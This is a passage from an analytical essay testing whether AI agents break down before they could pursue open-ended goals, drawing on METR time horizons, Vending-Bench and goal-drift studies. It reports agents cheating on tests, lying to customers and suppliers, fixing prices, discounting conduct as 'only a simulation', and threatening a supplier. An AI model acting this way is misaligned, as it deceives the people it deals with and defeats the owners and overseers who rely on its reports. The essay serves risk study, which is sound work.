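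A likely cause is the way companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as when choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

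The shop has both sorts of work. If the agent lowers the price of a kettle, it will see the effect on sales within days. If it stops selling kettles and moves into furniture, a year may pass before anyone knows whether that was wise, and even then market conditions may explain the result. Growing a business without limit takes many decisions of the second sort, so METR's result supports premise 2 better than anything in the main trend. The support is only partial, because poor judgment did not stop the models from designing useless evaluations, and it may not make a shop agent any less likely to move into furniture.

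METR had already found that agents did worse on more expensive work. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would get the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make the training one percent faster. METR based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model, and stressed that the number was very uncertain.

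Six models then attempted the contest from an already highly optimized starting point, with up to $10,000 for each run. At the human rate, that money should buy an improvement of about 4%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The speedrun is more like the shop than most of METR's tasks are, because there is always a faster time to aim for, just as there is always more profit to make. On this evidence, an agent told to keep improving something gets less from a large budget than a person would, which would slow an agent trying to accumulate resources. The evidence doesn't establish that the agent gives up. The contrast between older and newer models suggests that the limit is moving here too, though two small gains on one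 contest are too little to extrapolate from.

### The agent that cheats on the test

Everything so far assumes that METR can tell a success from a failure. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

The larger number is about 24 times the smaller, entirely because of a scoring decision. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals nearly a year and a half of progress.

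The strict figure, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the sensible one for most purposes, because someone who wants a working program has no use for an agent that tricks the program's tests. But it can mislead as evidence that delegation limits itself. A reader who adds up the failures will conclude that the agent broke down, when it may have kept going, run into a problem it couldn't solve as intended, and found another way to get the result marked as correct. Omohundro expected this behavior from a persistent optimizer facing a barrier.

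In the shop, no one reviews the agent's individual steps, and the owner looks at a profit figure once a week. An agent with Sol's habits might find that it can raise the figure by delaying refunds or recording a supplier's deposit as income. METR's test would count that against the agent, but the shop owner would see a good week and tell it to carry on. The owner of an unsupervised agent therefore needs to know how it behaves when honest methods run out, which the horizon under the strict scoring doesn't show.

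Reading the larger figure as evidence that an agent can persist for 270 hours would be just as wrong, because cheating is often a shortcut. An agent that edits a scoring file in two steps has avoided the long task, and those two steps are little evidence of whether it can pursue a plan for a month. The range is better evidence against premise 3, that agents fail harmlessly, than against premise 2.

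### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the 50% success threshold. He argued that reliability is the central problem of generative AI, and that a chart based on success only half the time does not address it. The model had reached the limit of METR's tasks only at that threshold. There was plenty of room left at 80%, and even more at 95%.

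The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 support his claim. If the fitted curve holds beyond the two published points, that agent succeeds 90% of the time on tasks about 7 minutes long and 95% of the time on tasks about 2 minutes long. A business that needed 95% reliability could therefore have trusted it only with very short tasks.

METR's reasons for not measuring a 99% horizon are mostly practical. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That expectation is reasonable, but Marcus is right that nobody has the data for those higher rates.

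Marcus's objection matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, who needs near-certain success. Anyone counting on the agent to stall before it becomes dangerous has to consider much lower success rates, because an agent too unreliable to employ can still complete a long task occasionally. Extending the same curve to longer tasks gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 20% chance of completing tasks of about 52 hours, more than ten times its headline horizon. That estimate lies outside the range METR tested and may well be wrong.

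Marcus also argued that much of the recent advance probably came from harnesses, code interpreters and checking tools rather than from larger models. The source of the gains matters for his dispute about whether scaling up language models will lead to general intelligence, but it makes little difference to the shop owner, who gets the model and the harness together.

### Clean tasks and messy work

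Other critics accept the numbers but deny that they describe real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to support the claim people make when they repost the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Lee describes what such tests leave out: workplace tasks are tied to other tasks and involve other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the work was done well.

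METR concedes most of this. It says its tasks are much cleaner than real economically valuable work, and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when a program scored it. METR also compares the professionals it timed to new hires or freelancers, who start with no knowledge of the project. Someone already familiar with the code would finish sooner, so a horizon of eight hours corresponds to less than eight hours of an established employee's work.

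METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) disputes the suggestion that the growth is peculiar to software. It applied a version of the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a sharper version of the criticism, based on success rates from inside AI companies. Those rates also show agents doing far worse on real work than the chart suggests.

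So the shop agent's horizon could be a small fraction of the one METR reports for the same model. That supports premise 2 today, but it supports premise 4 much less. If the horizon on messy work grows as fast as the horizon on clean work, doubling every 3.6 months, even an agent with a tenth of METR's reported horizon would reach that figure in about a year.

### How much the ruler can be trusted

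METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, a method Fithian criticized in October 2026 because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with time. One task may take two days because it has many routine steps, another because it depends on an idea that few people would have. METR's chart treats going from 4 minutes to 8 as the same progress as going from 16 hours to 32, but the two doublings may not be equally hard. If longer tasks mostly add more steps of the same kind, an agent that can manage a day's work might soon manage a month's, but the trend could slow without warning if they require new abilities.

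*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) partly answers this objection. It found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, so the measure captures something real. It also left out tasks that are long only because they repeat. But human time could rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still misstate how much harder one is than another.

The human times are also uncertain, and METR's original analysis treated them as exact. In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using code written almost entirely by AI. The reanalysis accounted for tasks that few people had attempted, tasks that no one had completed, and failed attempts, which METR's averages ignore. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of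 people who succeed at a task understate its difficulty when others fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, so the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up or down without changing its slope.

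An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, they would have finished sooner than a typical professional, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. Only recent models can do those tasks, so the chart would understate recent models' abilities most, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Only METR has the data needed to test this.

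For the delegation argument, the growth rate of the task length agents can complete matters more than its current level. Someone who believes that agents stall at 10 hours when they really stall at 23 is off by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of growth at the current rate. An error in the doubling time, however, produces a larger error in the estimated task length each year.

### A task with an end, a goal without one

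METR observed in 2025 that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. This is a milder form of premise 2, and the measurements support it, since every agent METR has tested does worse as tasks get longer. They also show that the task length at which agents fail has grown exponentially at a roughly steady rate for years.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, using tasks with a checkable end. It doesn't measure how long an agent will keep pursuing a goal that has no such end, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

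METR's definition of a task widens the gap further. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task, in METR's sense, is something like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

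Much of the work of running a shop is of the first kind. Answering a customer, adjusting a price and reordering mugs are short jobs, and a harness can pass the few facts that matter from one job to the next. A year of such work might never require a horizon longer than an hour or two. Taking over a competitor, or quietly building up accounts that the owner can't close, would be closer to the second kind, since each move depends on how the earlier ones turned out. An agent's horizon is some evidence of how soon agents could manage plans like those, but very little evidence of how long it can keep a shop open.

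## Experiments that leave agents running

METR's tests end when the agent submits its work, but in a continuing business, an agent that overpays a supplier in March has less to spend in April. Researchers have therefore built simulated businesses in which an agent's earlier decisions affect its later options. *AutoVend* (2026), one of these simulations, lists others that cover a supermarket, a cross-border shop, and up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. The earliest on its list involves a single vending machine.

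### Five hundred dollars and a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run at a profit. The agent looked up wholesalers online, emailed them orders and set prices. A second agent acted as the on-site worker, stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, product range, day of the week and weather. The machine cost $2 a day to operate. Each task was simple so that failures would come from the length of the run rather than from a difficult step.

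Each model had five runs. A run lasted for up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours and used about 25 million tokens. The harness was a basic loop that showed the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, the model had a notepad and two databases. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task played for five hours through a chat window.

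The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. These are six of the ten results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Share of the run completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
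| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock, worked out average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human player had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, as we would expect of early-2025 models if premise 2 (that today's agents break down early) is true.

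The researchers also tried removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. An unbounded optimizer would have tried just as hard to sell, since the machine is more profitable without the fee. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Although it was instructed to make money, it did little when nothing in the simulation forced it to act.

### A meltdown over two dollars a day

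The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered stock and assumed it had arrived once the delivery date came, although deliveries could come later in the day. It therefore told the second agent to fill the machine before there was any stock to put in it. It also misread the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business.

The agent searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed imaginary executives about a critical system failure, and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept being charged to its account, the agent took this for theft and reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that its assets now belonged to the FBI. It calculated that $24 had been stolen. It then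 wrote mock legal notices and declared the business "metaphysically impossible". Its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

Most of the other failures also began when the agent wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. A person would have waited for the confirmation email or checked again in the afternoon, but the agents mostly turned to something unrelated and didn't return to the task.

Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the models stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory became full with the day on which its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full by day 51 on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, before its memory filled on day 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a fairly strong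 relationship, so the individual dates are better evidence than the correlation. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse, which also counts against a simple shortage of memory.

The cause of the meltdowns affects how long the limit will last. To avoid them, agents needed to check a delivery twice, which a newer model or a line in the harness can make them do. If full memory had been the cause, they would have needed much larger context windows.

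### The whole year

Models did much better on the second version of the test, even though Andon Labs made the business harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent must now handle suppliers who try to cheat it, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, and the agent again starts with $500.

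*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, beating Gemini 3 Pro's record of $5,478. The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page now lists higher balances. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, nearly three times Gemini 3 Pro's balance.

None of the five runs behind GPT-6 Astra's average collapsed. The leaderboard gives a margin of $1,074 for the model. If even one run had finished near the original $500, that margin would have been at least three times as large, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The best model now gets through a simulated year without the kind of collapse that ruined runs in 2025.

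GPT-6 Astra still isn't very good at running a shop. It earns roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in the year. That estimate doesn't come from a person's actual run, but a gap this large suggests that agents, though they no longer stall, still earn far less than they could.

A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, with failures that Andon Labs associates with far weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes.

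The model did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful information each time. If so, a setting that makes a model reason better at each step can make it less persistent over a year, and an owner could restore the persistence by changing that one setting.

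The vending test's one-year limit also gives the agent a deadline, after which it has no reason to protect the business. Opus 4.8 even kept notes called "endgame_plan". The shop owner set no deadline, and a test with a known end can't show what an agent would do to stay in business indefinitely.

### What stronger models did for the money

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance. Several models followed this instruction further than most owners would want. Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer it had processed a refund, deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Andon Labs found similar conduct in Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

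Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate his prices. Control over a rival is a small example of an instrumental goal, because it helps an agent make a profit whatever it sells.

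Some of these cases come from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run competing vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five runs and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels.

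The worst-behaved models did not make the most money, which weakens the case for harder optimization. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every level of reasoning effort. In the Arena, it finished behind both its competitors, including the one that refused every cartel. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but its gullibility and empty machine explain the lower earnings at least as well as its scruples do. The best models now persistently pursue profit instead of stalling, sometimes dishonestly, but the dishonesty is not simply a by-product of being good at the task.

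Claude Opus 5 is another reason not to rely on a developer's own measurements. TechFeed notes that only days before reports of the model's conduct on the benchmark, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes it inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic attributes the record $11,182 balance to the Arena contest, but it comes from the solo test. In the Arena round of 24 July, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400.

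The models often identified the setting as a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its drinks prices by about 34%. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that models misbehaved more in the Arena than alone, so competition seems to contribute to the misbehavior along with the instruction.

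A model that deceives others in what it recognizes as a game may not do so in a real business, just as someone who bluffs at poker doesn't necessarily lie to their suppliers. But Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models can tell a simulation from reality reliably enough for the distinction to restrain them. Fable 5's reasoning also weakens this charitable reading. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing off a pricing agreement as market stabilization. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Good conduct that rests on fear of punishment is the kind Bostrom warned would last only as long as the circumstances did, and an agent has little to fear from a shop owner who checks one profit figure a week.

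### Goals that drift and goals that take over

An agent can also keep working hard while its goal changes. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this in simulated stock trading, where each agent was given a goal at the start and then faced pressure from its environment to pursue a competing one. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models still drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context got longer.

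*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation, and they mostly resisted the pressure. But when the models started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Owners create this situation whenever they upgrade the model behind an agent and keep its files. For example, a new shop agent that reads three months of notes about discounts may conclude that its job is to give discounts.

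Drift of this kind can go in any direction. The BioBlue benchmark (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift towards maximizing a single quantity. Its scenarios borrow from biology and economics. In some, a model has to keep a quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature, and too much is as bad as too little. In others, it has to balance several objectives, each with diminishing returns.

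The models usually understood the task and began well. After a period of success, some switched to increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the rest, and these seldom recovered. Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that the models are still biased towards pursuing one objective without bound, even though they appear balanced.

BioBlue is the most direct challenge to the idea that breaking down is safe, because its models break down into behavior that resembles an unbounded optimizer's. But the resemblance might be shallow. A model that raises a number several times and then copies its own previous moves will raise it forever without wanting more of anything. The scenarios also involve only exchanges of numbers, so an agent can't buy or hide anything or deceive anyone. To tell a copied habit from a goal, someone would have to block the model and see whether it looked for a way around.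 The difference may not matter to the shop at first, because an agent that doubles the advertising budget every week out of habit will empty the account as fast as one that does so on purpose. But the agent acting out of habit will probably stop when the card is declined.

### Accidents or steady pursuit

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which sort of failure to expect as models improve: consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, or erratic behavior that serves no goal. They ran models on the same problems many times and split the errors into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results scatter around their average. For a numerical answer,

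average squared error = bias² + variance,

and they define incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right price for a kettle is $30, and two agents are each wrong by $10 in every run. The agent that always charges $40 has an incoherence of 0. The agent that charges $20 in half of its runs and $40 in the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its average price is exactly right.

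The experiments covered multiple-choice questions, programming tasks, safety questions, and small networks trained to imitate an optimizer. In all of them, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy problems, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. In the imitation experiment, greater size reduced bias faster than variance, so the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

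That would reassure the shop owner, since an agent whose mistakes point in random directions can't accumulate much. The LessWrong user RobertM replied that the paper overstates its case, and the definition of incoherence shows why one might think so. Incoherence measures the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, not the total amount of error. If bias falls quickly and variance falls slowly, incoherence rises even though the model has improved on both.

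For example, we can score a run as 1 if the agent forms a cartel and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If the agent forms one with probability *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to *p*. Incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, is therefore 1 − *p*. Fable 5, with cartels in 9 of 12 runs, scores 25%, and Opus 4.8, with 4 of 12, scores 67%, so the better-behaved model is rated more incoherent. By this measure, any misconduct that is rare enough counts as almost entirely accidental. An agent that joins a cartel once in a hundred runs would score 99%, even though the cartel itself is well coordinated.

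The measure also compares separate runs, whereas the danger in the classic scenario comes from what happens within a single run. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" for an agent's consistency with a single developing plan from one step to the next. An agent can be coherent in this sense and still go in a different direction each time it starts. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs went very differently, yet in the shortest one it held the same false belief for hundreds of messages. Incoherence across runs makes it harder to predict which agents will go wrong, but it isn't evidence that an agent that has gone wrong will soon change course.

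### Catching an agent in the act

If some runs will go wrong unpredictably, an owner would like an alarm. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to build one from the record of which tools an agent calls. They ran 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for 23,392 attempts in all. At each step, their detector looks at the last five tool calls and computes the entropy,

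*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool *i*. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits, and calls to five different tools give 2.32. The detector reports a meltdown when *H* exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

On tasks that take people at least two hours, the detector went off in 19% of attempts by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of those by MiniMax M2.5. None of the other eight models exceeded 4%. Yet those two models also completed the largest share of the work on these tasks. Khanal and colleagues explain that capable models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control, while weaker models follow simple routines that never look chaotic but don't finish the task.

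The threshold suggests a more ordinary explanation. Five calls can exceed 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different tools, because a two-two-one split among three tools gives just 1.52. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web and runs a test will therefore set off the alarm while working normally. An agent stuck in a loop won't set it off, although the study's account of these spirals includes agents calling one tool over and over, which would lower the entropy. The detector would probably have missed the vending machine meltdown too, since that agent mainly sent one email after another. So the 19% measures scattered tool use, which may or may not be a meltdown, and a shop owner would need a separate alarm for repetition.

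*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about repetition. It placed agents in three small worlds with hidden rules: a grid of letters with unknown effects, a machine that transforms sequences, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms with three sets of genes. The agents had to experiment and then state the rules. People scored higher than all five models tested.

The researchers read the failed attempts and found that many agents had settled on an early assumption and kept acting on it whatever the results were. They call this in-context locking. As further evidence, they show that one model, GLM-4.5, became steadily more certain of its next word as a run went on. That fits with locking, but a model that was learning how the world worked would also become more certain.

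Luo and colleagues also argue that agents fail because of the length of the task, not the difficulty of the reasoning. When they raised the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.62%. Most of that drop occurs because the score is the share of rules identified, so finding the same number of rules gives a lower score when the grid has more of them. Multiplying the score by the number of rules gives the average number identified, which was 0.34 with one rule and 0.28 with two, three, four or five. The agent identified no more rules when there were more to find, which is what locking would look like, but the experiment isn't good evidence that persistence decays with length.

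Both groups tested notes as a remedy and got opposite results. Khanal and colleagues inserted the agent's accumulated notes into every step, which helped none of their ten models and harmed six. In *UltraHorizon*, results improved when the harness wiped the history as the context window was nearly full and prompted the agent to reread its notes. The results may differ because wiping the history removes the old habit along with the old text. As with Opus 4.8's reasoning setting, a small change in the harness greatly affected how long the agent stayed useful.

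### After the failure

Premise 3 holds that an agent that breaks down stops or fails harmlessly. Some failures in these experiments fit this premise well. In *Beyond pass@1*, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts that ended before it had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. In *UltraHorizon*, DeepSeek V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics laboratory from 71 to 12 once it could decide when to finish. The owner of an agent like this would get a poor report but suffer no other harm.

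Other agents kept running after they had stopped doing useful work. In its worst vending run, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote early in one run that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old delivery email that its stock had arrived, and it started selling again. An owner who had seen the message about failure and assumed that the agent was finished would have been wrong. In both cases the harness kept prompting the model to continue, so the run lasted until the harness ended it.

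In the failures that most clearly contradict the premise, the agent kept working but on something else. In another poor run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed its location for sales it had lost by failing to stock the machine. It began looking up permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day with growing threats, shortened his deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The supplier was simulated, but with a real email account the agent would have harassed a real person for weeks.

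None of these redirected agents came close to the classic scenario. Haiku's campaign was persistent but useless, and the daily fee used up its money while it was still making threats. A redirected goal is most worrying in an agent that can pursue it competently, but so far the two have appeared mostly in different models. The most extreme departures came from the weak models of 2025, and the year-long competence from the strong models of 2026. Fable 5's plan to make a rival dependent on its supplies came closest to combining the two in these simulations, and it arose without any breakdown. Premise 2 no longer holds for the best agents in a simulated year of simple retail, and Premise 3 never held for the agents that kept their email access after they broke down.

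## Records of agents at work

Everyone the vending agents dealt with was simulated. The most detailed records of agents doing real work come from OpenAI, which tracks how often they finish the research tasks its staff give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By comparison, METR had put the 50% horizon of a model it evaluated in March at 16 hours or more.

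### Inside OpenAI

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
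| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring. A training run can last for days, but each check on it is short and depends little on the one before. The shop has plenty of similar work, such as watching stock levels and answering customers. Building a new checkout system would be closer to the bottom of the table. So an agent might look after the shop for months and still be unable to do the engineering that a larger plan would need.

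At least in the first edition of these figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded by looking for evidence of how it had turned out. Task lengths were also estimates, because no one had timed a person doing the work. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This would make the success rates too high if outcomes are clearest for work that a program can check, since agents also do that work best. Some failures take time to show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions assignments that appeared complete but contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

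The September edition also recorded that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The count combines small clarifications with rescues from hopeless approaches. These agents had an expert nearby who knew what a good result looked like and cared whether they reached it. The shop owner, who sees one profit figure a week, would have missed most of the times the agents needed help.

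November's headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI had changed its method since the earlier figures, so the two sets don't form a single series.

People also kept the most open-ended part of the job. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who initially trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Other researchers complained that agents lacked taste in research and produced sloppy work that needed close review.

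Even so, the agents ran for longer. By October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May and about the same as nearly two agents running around the clock. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described an earlier figure, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, as three days of "research output". But OpenAI was measuring run time, so a night an agent spends on a bad approach adds as much to the total as a night it spends solving the problem.

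### Naam's sixteen minutes

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks these records discredit the charts people use to predict what agents will soon do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google had published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but that chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

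Naam compared these figures with what benchmarks would predict. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and among the models METR has measured, a score about five points higher goes with an 80% horizon twice as long. Predictions made this way were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

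OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. We can treat every task as if it had the middle length of its group on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer, and draw METR's type of curve through the two points.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
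| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's, although he adjusted the data and this calculation doesn't. It had hardly grown since March, and may not have grown at all, because rounding in the percentages could move either month's figure by as much as 30%. The 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, a doubling time of about five months, compared with METR's 3.6. The task length at which agents succeed one time in five grew fivefold to 18 hours, though that is well beyond the length of the tasks OpenAI reported on.

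Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. That rate makes sense for judging whether agents can replace researchers, though a demanding employer might want a higher one. For someone whose safety depends on agents stalling, the bottom row matters most, because it shows how often an agent gets unexpectedly far. On these numbers, success on long tasks became common much faster than reliable success on short tasks did.

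The curve may have flattened because researchers began delegating more kinds of work, including some that agents do badly whether the task is short or long. Short tasks would then fail more often even if the agents had not become worse at any kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates from 25% to 79% for different kinds of work, so a modest change in the mix could have a large effect.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. These changes could bias the success rate in either direction. It will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it. But researchers who come to trust agents will also give them harder problems, so a four-hour problem in October may be harder than one in March. OpenAI had observed in September that staff were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which makes the second effect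 plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

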